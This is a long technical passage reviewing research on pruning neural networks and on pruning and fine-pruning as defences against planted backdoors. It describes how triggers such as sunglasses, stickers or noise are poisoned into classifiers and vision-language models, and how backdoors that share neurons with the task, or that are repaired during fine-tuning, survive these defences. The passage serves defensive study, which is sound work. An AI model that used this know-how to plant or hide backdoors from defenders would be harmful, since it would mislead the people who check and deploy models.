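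In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect, called self-repair, when they removed single attention heads from several model families and tested them on general text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation alone, which amplifies what is left after a removal, as in Zhang's image transformer.

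It is unclear whether the later components respond to the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensation exists before any ablation. They propose that some components constantly counteract the main ones, and that removing a main component only ends that counteraction. They tested this by weakening the main neurons' signal in steps in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at other strengths within the normal range, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

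Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda do, but they studied one narrow task. On either account, removing only a main component during pruning understates its contribution. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the order of removal also matters here, because removing an opposing component first would make the main one look more important.

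These experiments measured changes in the model's scores, and accuracy is a cruder measure. The model's answer changes only when another answer scores higher, so the top answer's lead over the next one can shrink a lot before validation accuracy changes.

### How many examples the test needs

Validation accuracy is an estimate from a sample. If a network's true accuracy is p and the validation set has n independent examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

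standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 95% accuracy on 1,000 examples, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the measured accuracy can easily be more than a point off. A tolerance of 0.5 points is smaller than one standard error. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 47,500 examples. If a defender has only 100 clean images, ten for each of ten classes, the defender's accuracy estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, and a single image changes the measured accuracy by one point.

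The loop's comparison is somewhat more precise than this, because it tests the network on the same examples before and after each removal, so only the answers that change add noise. Suppose a removal makes eight correct answers wrong and three wrong answers correct, out of 1,000. Accuracy falls by 0.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.33 points. The true loss could still be anywhere from nothing to more than a point.

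If the pruning loop makes hundreds of decisions using the same validation set, it keeps the removals that happen to do little harm on those particular examples. The final accuracy therefore has to be measured on separate test data.

Rarely used neurons are harder still to assess. Suppose the network needs a certain neuron for one input in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 random validation examples include no such input is

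(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

so in nine cases out of ten, the neuron looks useless. A 95% chance of including at least one such input requires about 30,000 examples. Even then, a single new error is far below any usual tolerance. On 1,000 examples, a tolerance of 0.5 points allows five additional errors, which could be all the examples that need a particular neuron.

A defender could remove a backdoor neuron without losing clean accuracy, because clean accuracy may not depend on that neuron. For the same reason, the pruning loop can remove neurons needed for rare legitimate inputs, and you can't tell from clean accuracy which kind was removed.

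### Damage that average accuracy hides

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied where pruned image classifiers lose accuracy. They gradually removed the smallest weights during training, rather than whole neurons. On ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), they trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each of four pruning levels to separate the effect of pruning from chance differences between training runs.

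For each class, they tested whether its accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. For each image, they checked whether the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative shift | Images whose most common answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
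| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At 50% pruning, overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but accuracy on 170 classes shifted relative to the average, and the average loss was much larger than the average gain. At 90%, the most common answer changed for about a tenth of the 50,000 test images.

With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance level, about 50 classes would pass the test by chance, so a count of 68 is weak evidence of uneven damage. The image counts probably include many borderline cases, since storing weights at lower precision changed the most common answer for 2,019 images but left accuracy almost unchanged at 76.65%. At 70% and 90% pruning, the class and image counts are both well above these levels.

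The affected images were often hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only about 40% of them correctly. In a study, 85 participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images they saw, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the changed answers may therefore not be real errors. But 44% of the affected images required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Hooker and colleagues conclude that much of a network's apparently excess capacity helps it with unusual examples.

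Liebenwein and colleagues studied the same problem by varying the test images. They pruned networks with the loop described above, then measured prune potential on clean images and on images with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions. They compared each pruned network with its original on the same images, so the original's errors on corrupted images do not count against pruning. The table shows the share of parameters they could remove by pruning either the smallest filters or the smallest individual weights. The first three networks classify small images from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and ResNet18 classifies images from ImageNet.

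| Network | Filters, clean images | Filters, corrupted images | Weights, clean images | Weights, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 65.0% | 55.3% | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | 85.4% | 66.3% | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | 86.2% | 75.7% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | 13.7% | 13.5% | 85.8% | 63.6% |

How much spare capacity a network seems to have depends on the images used to test it. On clean images, single-weight pruning can remove 98% of the weights from both VGG16 and WRN16-8. On corrupted images, it can remove an average of 81% from VGG16 and 96% from WRN16-8 across many kinds of corruption. For ResNet20, the prune potential under some kinds of noise was close to zero, so almost any pruning lowered accuracy by more than the tolerance allowed.

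Liebenwein and colleagues suggest measuring a network's spare capacity by its minimum or average prune potential across several tasks. By that measure, some neurons that appear unnecessary on a clean validation set are needed for harder inputs.

### Compressed language models

Testing a language model also involves choosing an answer format, since the same question can be asked in different formats. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. They tested it on 200 questions about short texts in each of nine languages. When the model had to write the answer, its accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

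They then took the questions that the original model had answered correctly in both written and multiple-choice form. For 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English, the pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. Across languages, the drop as a fraction of the accuracy that could be lost was 0.21 for written answers and 0.05 for multiple choice. A loop that used the multiple-choice score would have classified many more weights as unnecessary.

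In most of these cases, the answer was still among the model's likely continuations. The median rank of its first word or word fragment was 3.5. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, at least one was correct for 57.0% of questions before pruning and 56.3% after. However, smaller Qwen3 models also lost the ability to pick the right option.

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) studied which abilities models lose first. They damaged eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways, including silencing random neurons and pruning weights with Wanda or SparseGPT, and tested them on 16 tasks. Within a model, different kinds of random damage affected the tasks in nearly the same order (median correlation 0.90). The order under compression was close to the order under random damage (median correlation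 0.875).

Pruned models lost a task early if the intact model had scored the right answer only slightly above the alternatives. Within a task, they lost rare facts before common ones. For example, a model was more likely to keep the capital of a country if the names of the country and its capital often appeared together in a large collection of web and other text. Models also lost the ability to write an answer before the ability to choose one. A validation set of multiple-choice questions about common facts would therefore miss the abilities most at risk.

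The regularity held only for short answers. The order was less stable in long tasks such as coding and multi-step reasoning. It also did not carry over from one model to another under GPTQ, a method that stores weights at lower precision. Wang and Bagci list these among their four failed preregistered predictions.

### Broader tests, class checks and output comparisons

The most direct response to these problems is a broader validation set. Wang and Bagci's results suggest that a language model's set should include rare facts, tasks with small margins and answers that the model has to write. Labelled answers are also hard to avoid, because damaged models kept producing fluent answers in the requested form, their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy, and no label-free signal that Wang and Bagci tested predicted the loss of accuracy across models.

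Broader data can also help during retraining. When Liebenwein and colleagues added nine kinds of corruption to the training images, the networks regained much of their prune potential on other kinds. However, these other kinds resembled the ones in training, and pruning still did disproportionate harm under some of them. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all if the inputs are likely to change unexpectedly, and recommend pruning to the full extent only if training can cover every change.

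Checking each class separately would reveal the uneven losses that Hooker and colleagues found, but it leaves fewer examples for each estimate. ImageNet's test set has 50 images per class. At 77% accuracy, the standard error for one class in one network is about 6 points, so a loss of several points in that class could be indistinguishable from noise. Training 30 networks per pruning level reduces the effect of chance differences between training runs, but few people who prune a network have the resources to do this.

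One can also compare the pruned network's outputs with the original's. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counts flips, the share of answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse. If pruning makes 20 correct answers out of 1,000 wrong and 20 wrong answers correct, accuracy is unchanged but 4% of the answers have flipped. The paper also uses KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next word:

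KL = sum over words of P × log(P / Q)

where P is the original model's probability and Q the compressed model's. It is zero when the two agree exactly, and it can register a shrinking margin before any answer changes. Calculating it requires no correct answers, only inputs.

A tolerance for KL divergence does not transfer easily between datasets. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares 802 compressed or otherwise altered configurations. The same divergence meant fewer changed decisions on a set of mathematics problems than on ordinary text, because a few words accounted for most of the divergence on the mathematics problems.

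Output comparison also uses the original network as the standard, which suits compression better than backdoor removal. Liebenwein and colleagues found that pruned networks agreed with their originals on noisy images more often than a separately trained network did. They did not study backdoors, but a pruned network that behaves like its original on unfamiliar inputs might also respond to a trigger in the same way.

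## Pruning the neurons that clean inputs leave inactive

The best-known pruning defence uses the prune-and-validate loop to remove neurons in order of their average activation on clean inputs, starting with the least active. It builds on Gu and colleagues' finding that some neurons in their road-sign classifier activated only when the trigger was present.

### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

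Gu and colleagues recorded average activations in the classifier's last convolutional layer over clean images and over images with the trigger. They subtracted one set of averages from the other and found that the trigger affected only three groups of neurons in that layer.

The backdoor was harder to find in earlier layers. The digit classifiers had filters in their first layer that seemed dedicated to the trigger, but the road-sign classifier had none. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because road signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. The network may therefore build its trigger detector over several layers, as it does for other complex shapes.

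The same neurons still responded to the trigger after the network had learned a new task. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of the US road-sign classifier and retrained the remaining layers on clean Swedish signs. The new classifier was right on 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered ones. A Swedish classifier built from a US network without the backdoor was right on 72.7% of clean signs and 70.2% of triggered ones. They did not retrain the convolutional layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning of the whole network.

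They also amplified the three groups of neurons before the retraining. At the strongest setting, accuracy on triggered signs dropped to 30.8%, which is good evidence that these neurons help cause the errors and don't merely react to the sticker. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 59.4%, so the neurons affect the ordinary task too, at least when amplified.

### The pruning defence

Liu and colleagues found similar neurons in backdoored face and speech classifiers. Their pruning defence removes such neurons in four steps:

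1. Run the network on clean validation data and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure accuracy on the validation data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, following the original ranking, until accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because fewer neurons are active for each feature in later layers, so removing one there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour. The defence needs little computation because the defender only has to run the network, not train it.

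They observed that pruning goes through roughly three phases. At first it removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which changes nothing. It then removes neurons that only triggered inputs activate, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally it removes neurons that clean inputs activate, so clean accuracy starts to fall and the defender stops.

The toy network goes through the same phases. Its backdoor neuron h3 and idle neuron h4 tie for the lowest average activation, so either can be pruned first. The table shows the results of removing h4 first, with attack success calculated over the three triggered inputs whose correct answer is 0.

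| Neurons removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | – |
| h4 | 100% | 100% | Idle neurons |
| h4, h3 | 100% | 0% | Backdoor neurons |
| h4, h3, h1 | 100% | 0% | Task neurons |
| h4, h3, h1, h2 | 75% | 0% | Task neurons |

Removing h1 doesn't reduce accuracy because h2 duplicates it. The order of the first two phases depends on chance here, so a defender who removed only one of the layer's four neurons would have a 50% chance of leaving the backdoor in place. The defence works reliably only if the defender keeps pruning until clean accuracy falls.

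### Results on faces, speech and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on three attacks from earlier papers. The face classifier distinguished 1,283 people, with 100 images of each. They planted its backdoor by adding sunglasses to images of 180 people and relabelling those images as the target person. The speech classifier learned spoken digits from 3,000 clean recordings and 300 with an added noise pattern. They trained the traffic-sign network on the original images and a copy of each with the trigger added and a random wrong label.

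The table shows attack success before pruning and after stopping at an accuracy loss of 4 points.

| Task | Trigger | Attacker's aim | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A particular pair of sunglasses | One chosen person's name | 99% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | A noise pattern | The next digit up | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic-sign recognition | A Post-it note | Any wrong type of sign | 98% | 35% |

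In all three networks, attack success fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. For the speech and traffic-sign networks, which have 256 neurons in that layer, that is about 174 to 210 neurons. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point, so most of the layer was unnecessary for the task on these validation data, as the theory of spare capacity predicts.

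The 4-point allowance was enough to pass this threshold in these three networks. A defender can't see the threshold, though, and the same allowance may not be enough in another network.

Some of the 35% attack success rate left on traffic signs comes from the sticker itself, which can confuse even a network without a backdoor. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a classifier without a backdoor was right on 90.0% of plain signs and 82.0% of signs with a sticker. The formula used for the traffic-sign attack, one minus the ratio of the two accuracies, would give that classifier an attack success rate of about 9%. If the networks are comparable, most of the 35% is still due to the backdoor.

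### When the backdoor and the task share neurons

Liu and colleagues then asked whether a backdoor needs separate neurons. They trained new versions of the three networks in which the backdoor and the task relied on the same neurons in the last convolutional layer. In the new face network, about 84% of that layer's neurons were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, and both kinds of input activated the rest. In the traffic-sign and speech networks, the shared neurons made up between 3% and 15% of the layer.

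The shared backdoors worked almost as well as the original ones. Attack success was the same as before on faces and speech, and about 90% on traffic signs. Clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of the original backdoored networks' accuracy on faces and speech, and about three points lower on traffic signs.

Pruning dormant neurons no longer helped. On faces, clean accuracy fell first, and the attack kept working until clean accuracy was below 23%, when the classifier was useless. On speech, clean accuracy and attack success fell together, and reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55 points instead of 4. On traffic signs, attack success stayed high even as pruning hurt performance on the task.

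A neuron can serve both clean inputs and the backdoor because the next layer can respond differently to a moderate activation than to a very strong one. A trigger could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. So although data poisoning often produces dormant backdoor neurons, a backdoor can work without them.

### What fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning on clean data is another possible defence, but it has the opposite weakness. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Consider a neuron that adds up its inputs to a total z, outputs a = ReLU(z), and passes this to one neuron in the next layer through an output weight v. Its gradients on one example are

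gradient for the output weight = e × a

gradient for an incoming weight = e × v × s × x

where e is the rate at which the loss changes with the next neuron's total, x is the input that the incoming weight multiplies, and s is 1 if z is above zero and 0 if it is below. When the neuron is inactive, a and s are both zero, so both gradients are zero as well. If this happens on every clean example, fine-tuning leaves the neuron's weights as they were.

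In the toy network, t is 0 on all clean inputs, so h3 never fires and fine-tuning on those inputs doesn't change its weights. After any amount of this fine-tuning, h3 would still add 1 to the sum whenever t = 1. Many training procedures also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would weaken h3, but usually slowly.

Fine-tuning can change the weights of shared neurons because clean inputs activate them, so their gradients are generally not zero. These changes can disrupt the backdoor, but as a side effect, because the loss on clean data measures only performance on the task.

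Liu and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in fine-pruning, which first removes dormant neurons and then fine-tunes the remaining network. If the backdoor has its own neurons, pruning should remove them, and fine-tuning should repair most of the damage to task performance. If the backdoor shares neurons with the task, pruning should remove only idle neurons, so the defender depends on fine-tuning to change the ones that remain.

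### How well fine-pruning worked

The table compares fine-pruning with fine-tuning alone on the same three tasks. "Separate" refers to the original attacks, whose backdoor neurons were dormant on clean inputs. "Shared" refers to the versions in which the backdoor used the task's neurons. For the original attacks, the paper's starting rates here differ by about a point from those it gives for the pruning experiment.

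| Task | Backdoor neurons | Attack success, no defence | After fine-tuning alone | After fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before and after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Separate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Faces | Shared | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4%, 97.7% |
| Speech | Separate | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Speech | Shared | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% | 98.8%, 98.6% |
| Traffic signs | Separate | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |
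| Traffic signs | Shared | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0%, 87.4% |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row and never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. But on traffic signs, it left attack success at 29% for the separate backdoor and 37% for the shared one. Liu and colleagues point out that this attack is easier because any wrong answer counts as a success. Both figures are still well above the roughly 9% success rate that a sticker might produce in a network without a backdoor.

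The traffic-sign results fit the explanation based on gradients. Fine-tuning hardly affected the separate backdoor but more than halved the success of the shared one. The results on the other two tasks fit less well. On faces, fine-tuning alone removed the separate backdoor completely, although it was not supposed to change that backdoor's neurons. Those neurons may have been slightly active on some clean images, or later layers may have changed enough that the neurons no longer affected the output. On speech, fine-tuning left more of the shared backdoor than of the separate one.

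On the shared speech backdoor, fine-pruning reduced attack success to zero, while fine-tuning alone left it at 52%. If pruning had removed only idle neurons, the two methods should have done about equally well. Unless the gap is due to chance differences between training runs, pruning must have contributed something that the simple explanation leaves out.

Liu and colleagues compared the defences by subtracting attack success rate from clean accuracy. On speech, fine-tuning scored 0.56 against the separate backdoor and 0.47 against the shared one, while fine-pruning scored 0.97 and 0.99. Fine-pruning is therefore the better choice for a defender who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect. It also scored clearly higher on traffic signs, but the two methods were practically tied on faces.

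Liu and colleagues could not rule out that some backdoors would survive fine-pruning. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and from some starting points it might settle on a solution that works well on clean data but still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, but at the extreme the defender would be training from scratch, which they wanted to avoid. Fine-tuning took only a few minutes on high-end graphics cards in their experiments.

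All three networks were also convolutional networks with ReLU neurons. Liu and colleagues said they could not be sure the defence would work on recurrent networks, which were then common in language processing.

### Fine-pruning as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compare new defences with fine-pruning, but they apply it in different ways. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses a stopping rule close to the original. It prunes the least active neurons, choosing the highest pruning ratio between 10% and 95% that keeps performance on clean data within 2.5% of the baseline, then fine-tunes on 1,000 clean examples. It applies this procedure only to the adapter, a small module attached to the main model.

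Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, instead pruned a fixed 20% and then fine-tuned for 50 passes over a clean set 5% the size of the training data. They tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (43 classes of traffic signs) and TinyImageNet (200 classes of objects). The table shows the attack success rate after fine-pruning, rounded to whole percentages. Before fine-pruning, every attack succeeded at least 97% of the time.

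| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A pasted picture of a sunflower | 100% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| Trojan | A small sunflower on a transparent background | 2% | 100% | 99% | 3% |
| Blend | A faint cartoon picture over the whole image | 14% | 98% | 0% | 18% |
| WaNet | A slight warping of the image | 1% | 11% | 0% | 1% |
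| IAB | A different trigger for each image | 0% | 76% | 0% | 1% |
| Lira | A learned pattern that people can't see | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 20% | 65% | 33% | 14% |

Fine-pruning almost eliminated some backdoors and left others untouched. It did worst against BadNets, the type of attack that inspired the defence, and better against several attacks with subtler triggers. The results also depended on the dataset. After fine-pruning, the Trojan attack still succeeded 2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 100% of the time on GTSRB.

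These failures did not show up in clean accuracy. On GTSRB, average clean accuracy rose from 94.2% to 94.8%, although the attacks still succeeded 65% of the time on average. Clean accuracy fell noticeably only on TinyImageNet, from 62.2% to 58.5%.

Iwahana and colleagues also tested four later defences that try to identify backdoor neurons. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, all four did worse than fine-pruning, leaving average attack success between 29% and 63%. On GTSRB, three of the four did better than fine-pruning. The researchers' own proposed method left average attack success below 3% on each dataset, though they ran the comparison themselves.

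The fixed ratio may explain some of the failures. Liu and colleagues had to remove 68% to 82% of the last layer before attack success fell, far more than the 20% pruned here. Clean accuracy on GTSRB did not drop, so their stopping rule might have allowed a defender to prune much more. But the networks differ, so the old threshold may not apply.

However, heavier pruning doesn't always help. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) varied the pruning threshold from 10% to 90% on networks that locate objects in images and found no setting with an acceptable trade-off. For three detectors, attack success fell below 50% only at thresholds above 50% to 70%, and by then pruning had severely damaged detection on clean images. The paper concludes that the attack weakened because the whole detector was collapsing.

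Heavier pruning even raised the success of ODA, a family of attacks that make the detector miss an object. A detector damaged by pruning probably misses more objects with or without a trigger.

The fine-tuning step can also undo the effect of pruning. Iwahana and colleagues pruned 20% of neurons in a different order, based on an estimate of how strongly the trigger affects each neuron. On GTSRB, this reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack from 100% to 0.3%, but fine-tuning on clean data raised it back to 98.8%. On CIFAR-10, pruning reduced the BadNets success rate to 37.7%, and fine-tuning restored it to 100%. But fine-tuning lowered the success rate of the Lira attack on CIFAR-10 from 87.6% to 26.0%.

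Pruning may have interrupted the backdoor without removing all of it, and retraining the surrounding weights may then have repaired the connection. Liu and colleagues saw no such recovery in their three networks, but a defender who finds no backdoor in a pruned network still can't assume that none will appear after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning without pruning is just as inconsistent. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied it to BadNets backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers, using two set-ups that differed in network design and in the share of poisoned training images. Fine-tuning reduced attack success to 5% or less in all 11 runs of one set-up, but in only one of eight runs of the other, where attack success still averaged 37%. Such differences between set-ups, rather than whether the backdoor had its own neurons, may partly explain the mixed results that Liu and colleagues got from fine-tuning.

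The small accuracy loss from fine-pruning in 2018 also depends on how much clean data the defender has. When Xu and colleagues applied fine-pruning to networks that had no backdoor, accuracy fell by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. A defender with few clean examples should therefore expect to lose some accuracy even if the network has no backdoor.

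## Whether pruning finds the smallest network, and whether that network can hold a backdoor

Pruning the toy network by average activation left one neuron and no backdoor. This suggests removing backdoors by pruning a network to the smallest one that can do the task, so that it has no room for anything else. That works only if pruning reaches the smallest network and that network has no backdoor, and neither is certain.

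### Three meanings of "smallest"

"The smallest network for a task" can mean:

- the smallest architecture that can learn the task from scratch
- the smallest network that computes the same function as a given network
- the smallest circuit inside a given network, meaning the fewest neurons that still do the task when the rest are ablated

An architecture with one hidden neuron is enough to learn the toy network's task. With no hidden neurons, the network would give the same answer for every input. Reproducing the original weighted sum on all eight inputs takes two neurons, h3 and h1, with h1's output weight doubled to 1. The smallest circuit for the task is a single neuron, either h1 or h2.

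Whether a backdoor survives depends on which kind of small network one is looking for. A network trained from scratch on clean data inherits nothing from the attacker's weights. A smaller network that computes the same function as the original keeps the backdoor, because that function includes the outputs for triggered inputs. Pruning produces a circuit inside the original network, which may or may not keep the backdoor.

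### Why pruning can stop too early

Pruning in ranked order is a greedy method. Each step makes the removal that looks best at that point, regardless of how it affects later removals. If the loop tries every remaining neuron before it stops, no single neuron can be dropped from the final set, but a smaller set may still exist.

Suppose neurons a, b and c all compute ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with output weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the threshold is still 0.4. If the loop removes b and c first, a remains and contributes 0.5, which is above the threshold. If it removes a first, b and c together also contribute 0.5, but each contributes only 0.25 alone. The loop then can't remove either one, so it stops with two neurons, although a alone would have been enough.

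Neurons can also cancel each other out. Consider three neurons that together contribute

2 × tanh(x + 1) + 1 × tanh(x + 1) + 3 × tanh(−x − 1)

where tanh is a smooth activation function for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The total is always zero, so all three can go. But removing only one or two of them changes the output, so a loop that tests one neuron at a time keeps them all.

Testing every combination would avoid both problems, but a layer of 256 neurons has about 10^77 possible subsets.

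### Exact and approximate compression

For one simple kind of network, finding the smallest exact equivalent is easy. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studied networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. The paper builds on a theorem that Sussmann proved in 1992, which says that such a network can lose a neuron without changing its function only in these cases:

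1. A neuron's outgoing weight is zero, so it contributes nothing.
2. A neuron's incoming weight is zero, so it contributes a constant, which the output bias can absorb.
3. Two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, so one neuron can replace both if it takes the sum of their outgoing weights.
4. Two neurons have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases, so one can replace both if it takes the difference of their outgoing weights.

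Farrugia-Roberts turned these conditions into an algorithm that removes constant neurons, merges matching ones and deletes any merged neuron whose outgoing weight is zero. The result is always the smallest network of this kind that computes the same function. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of neurons. In the example above, merging gives an outgoing weight of 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, so the algorithm deletes all three neurons.

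Pruning alone can't merge neurons, because merging changes the weights of those that remain. Weight settings that allow any exact compression are also a vanishingly small share of all possible settings, although training may make them more likely.

Networks that are nearly compressible are a more realistic case. These can be reduced to fewer neurons if each weight may change by up to a small amount ε. Farrugia-Roberts proved that deciding whether such changes can reduce a network to a given number of neurons is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

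The difficulty comes from choosing which neurons to merge. Each neuron corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its incoming weight and its bias. A group of neurons can merge if one square with sides of 2ε covers all their points. Finding the fewest neurons then means covering all the points with as few squares as possible, which is a hard problem in general.

A greedy method is fast but gives only an upper bound on the smallest number of groups. Suppose three neurons have equal biases and incoming weights of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, with ε = 0.1. If the method starts a group at 5.0, the neuron at 5.1 joins it, but the one at 5.2 is too far away and starts a second group. If the method starts at 5.1, all three neurons form one group.

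Farrugia-Roberts stresses that the proof covers the worst case and that networks met in practice may be easy to compress. The proof also concerns small changes in weights rather than validation accuracy. But pruning against a validation set is also hard in the worst case, as a simple example shows. Suppose each neuron fires on some of the validation examples, the correct answer is always 1, and the network answers 1 if at least one neuron fires. Keeping full accuracy with the fewest neurons then means finding the smallest group in which at least one neuron fires on every example. This is the set cover problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method either.

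The size at which the loop stops is therefore only an upper bound on how many neurons the task needs.

### Lottery tickets and training from scratch

Other researchers have studied how small an architecture can be and still learn a task. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could match the full network's accuracy if trained alone for at most as many steps.

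"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" describes training a network, removing its smallest weights, resetting the remaining weights to their values before training, and training again. In small image classifiers, subnetworks less than a fifth of the original size matched the full network's accuracy. The same subnetworks did much worse with new random starting weights, so the starting values seemed to matter as well as the connections.

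In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, also from 2019, Zhuang Liu and colleagues (not the Liu who introduced fine-pruning) concluded instead that methods that remove whole channels are useful mainly for finding a good architecture, not for preserving trained weights. They trained pruned architectures from new random weights, and for these methods the results were often as good as those from fine-tuning the pruned network. They also found that the lottery ticket's starting values gave no advantage when they trained in larger steps.

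Later work qualified both findings. In larger networks, Frankle and colleagues had to reset the weights to values from early in training, because resetting them to their original values didn't work. In 2020, Renda, Frankle and Carbin found that pruned networks did better when retrained with the larger steps used in the original training than when fine-tuned as usual. The earlier comparisons may therefore have underrated the inherited weights.

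None of these experiments identifies the smallest architecture. They can show that a given size is enough to learn the task, but a smaller network that fails might have succeeded with other starting weights or more training. Few defenders could train a small network from scratch anyway, because that usually takes far more clean data than they have.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

Looking for the smallest circuit inside a trained network is closer to what a defender does when pruning. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models they trained on Python code. They set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step to encourage the models to keep different tasks separate. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

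They then pruned the models for 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. They removed units called nodes, which include neurons, single channels within attention heads, and the points where a layer reads or writes information. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. They learned masks to choose which nodes to remove and replaced each removed node's output with its average, as Zhang later did with an image transformer. They aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

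Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same general performance. Learned masks found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by a gradient score did, so a circuit found by ranking alone can be much larger than the task needs.

Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite ablation, removing only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task fell severely, so the rest of the model had no complete backup for the circuit, unlike in the name-copying example from GPT-2 small.

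The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer fires on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

Even this search didn't find the minimum automatically. Gao and colleagues tuned it with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task, but it still left a few nodes with negligible effect, which they removed by hand. The main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them, so the same components could take part in other behaviour.

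A small circuit can perform its task correctly and still fail on unusual inputs. One model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would mislead the model, and it did close a simple list with two brackets instead of one. Nobody had planted this error, but the extra brackets work much like a backdoor trigger, and they act through the components that do the task.

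### Why a small circuit can mislead

The smaller circuits came from training with sparse weights, which took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training ordinary models of similar ability. Pruning an ordinary model after training may not have the same effect. When Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image transformer, the circuits for individual classes didn't get smaller. Circuits that reproduced their models' decisions equally well averaged 15.0% of the nodes (about 11,100) in the unpruned model and 15.6% to 15.9% in the pruned ones.

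The pruned circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights can organise a computation around few connections, while pruning after training only removes connections from an already organised computation. The experiments removed individual weights, so removing whole neurons could have a different effect.

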